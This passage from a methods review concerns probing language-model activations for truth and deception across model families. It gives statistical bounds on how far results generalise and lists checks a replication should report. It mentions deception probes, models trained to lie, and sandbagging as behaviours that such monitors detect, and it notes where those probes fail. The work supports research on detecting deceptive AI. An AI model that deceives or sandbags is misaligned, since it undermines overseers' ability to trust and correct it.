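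The reversal under negation that Vicidomini found in Qwen2.5-1.5B is probably real too, at least at the layer he tested, because a general truth direction worked on the same statements. It is less certain that the reversal distinguishes Qwen from Llama. Probes in Llama-3.1-8B also reversed in early layers, and probes in the Qwen model may recover in later layers. Testing every layer of a Qwen and a Llama model of equal size would help separate the effect of model family from the effects of size and depth.

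### How many families a claim rests on

Even a careful replication covers only a few families. Suppose that a share p of all model families would show some result, and that researchers pick n families independently and at random. The chance that all n show it is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all agreeing | 95% lower bound on p |
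|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 90% |

Agreement in three families out of three is therefore compatible with a result that is absent from almost two thirds of families. If all eight of eight families agree, the lower bound on the share of families that show the result rises to 69%, but one failure among the eight would reduce it to 53%. Sadeghi and Becker's transfer results come from three families, and Wu and Wei's size trends come from five.

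Results should be counted by family rather than by model. Cooney and colleagues refitted Apollo's deception probe in 31 models from nine developers, and it beat chance in all of them. Treating the models as independent would put the lower bound on the probe's success rate at 91%, while counting developers puts it at 72%. Martorell and Bianchi describe their averages as inferences only about the eight models they tested.

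Even these bounds are too optimistic, because model families are not independent. Developers train on much of the same public web text and use similar architectures. Llama, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Phi-4, for example, all use a form of gated linear unit in their feed-forward blocks. Developers also link families through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen model in *No Answer Needed*, for example, is a Qwen model trained on text from DeepSeek's R1. If eight families formed three groups whose members always gave the same result, agreement among all eight would be no stronger evidence than agreement among three, and the lower bound would be 37% again.

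Researchers don't choose families at random either. They tend to use popular models that fit on their hardware, and they cannot probe closed models without the developer's help. They also often test different families on the same materials, so a confound in those materials can produce the same result in every family. This may have happened when roleplay probes reversed on sandbagging in five Llama and Gemma models.

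These problems weaken a claim that a finding holds in all language models more than they weaken a counterexample. One well-measured failure refutes such a claim, however similar the other families are, so it is worth checking carefully that the failure is not a measurement error.

### What a replication should report

Each check below would expose a problem that has already occurred in at least one study. Several require only activations the researcher has already saved.

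| What to report | Problem it would expose | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The largest coordinate's share of the variance, at the layer and token probed | The raw mean difference collapsed or reversed in Gemma 3 | Martorell and Bianchi |
| Results with and without a correction for variance | The plain mean difference made truthfulness look weakly encoded in Gemma | Sadeghi and Becker |
| Scores at every layer, with the final layer chosen on separate data | Two layers that looked equally good on clean data gave very different results on new styles | Kumar |
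| The exact token read, the template and any beginning-of-sequence token | Massive activations appeared or vanished in Gemma 2 depending on one token | Owen and colleagues |
| Several prompts in each model, and the model used to tune them | A prompt that helped Qwen harmed Llama | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| The number format, with at least one model tested in two formats | Gemma 3's activations exceeded the range of float16 | Owen and colleagues |
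| The number of labels in each class for each model, and a check of what the labelled replies contain | Many replies labelled deceptive gave the correct answer | Kumar |
| AUROC on new kinds of data without flipping the sign, and accuracy at a fixed cut-off | A deception probe still ranked trained lies above chance, but its cut-off was nearly useless | Cooney and colleagues |
| The score of a classifier that sees only the text | Text alone predicted success on trivia better than the probe in most models | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
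| Steering effects beside those of random directions, at equal disturbance of unrelated text | Pushes of different relative strength made Llama and Qwen hard to compare | Sun, Yan and colleagues |
| Every family tried, including failures, with models grouped by developer | Thirty-one models came from only nine developers | Cooney and colleagues |
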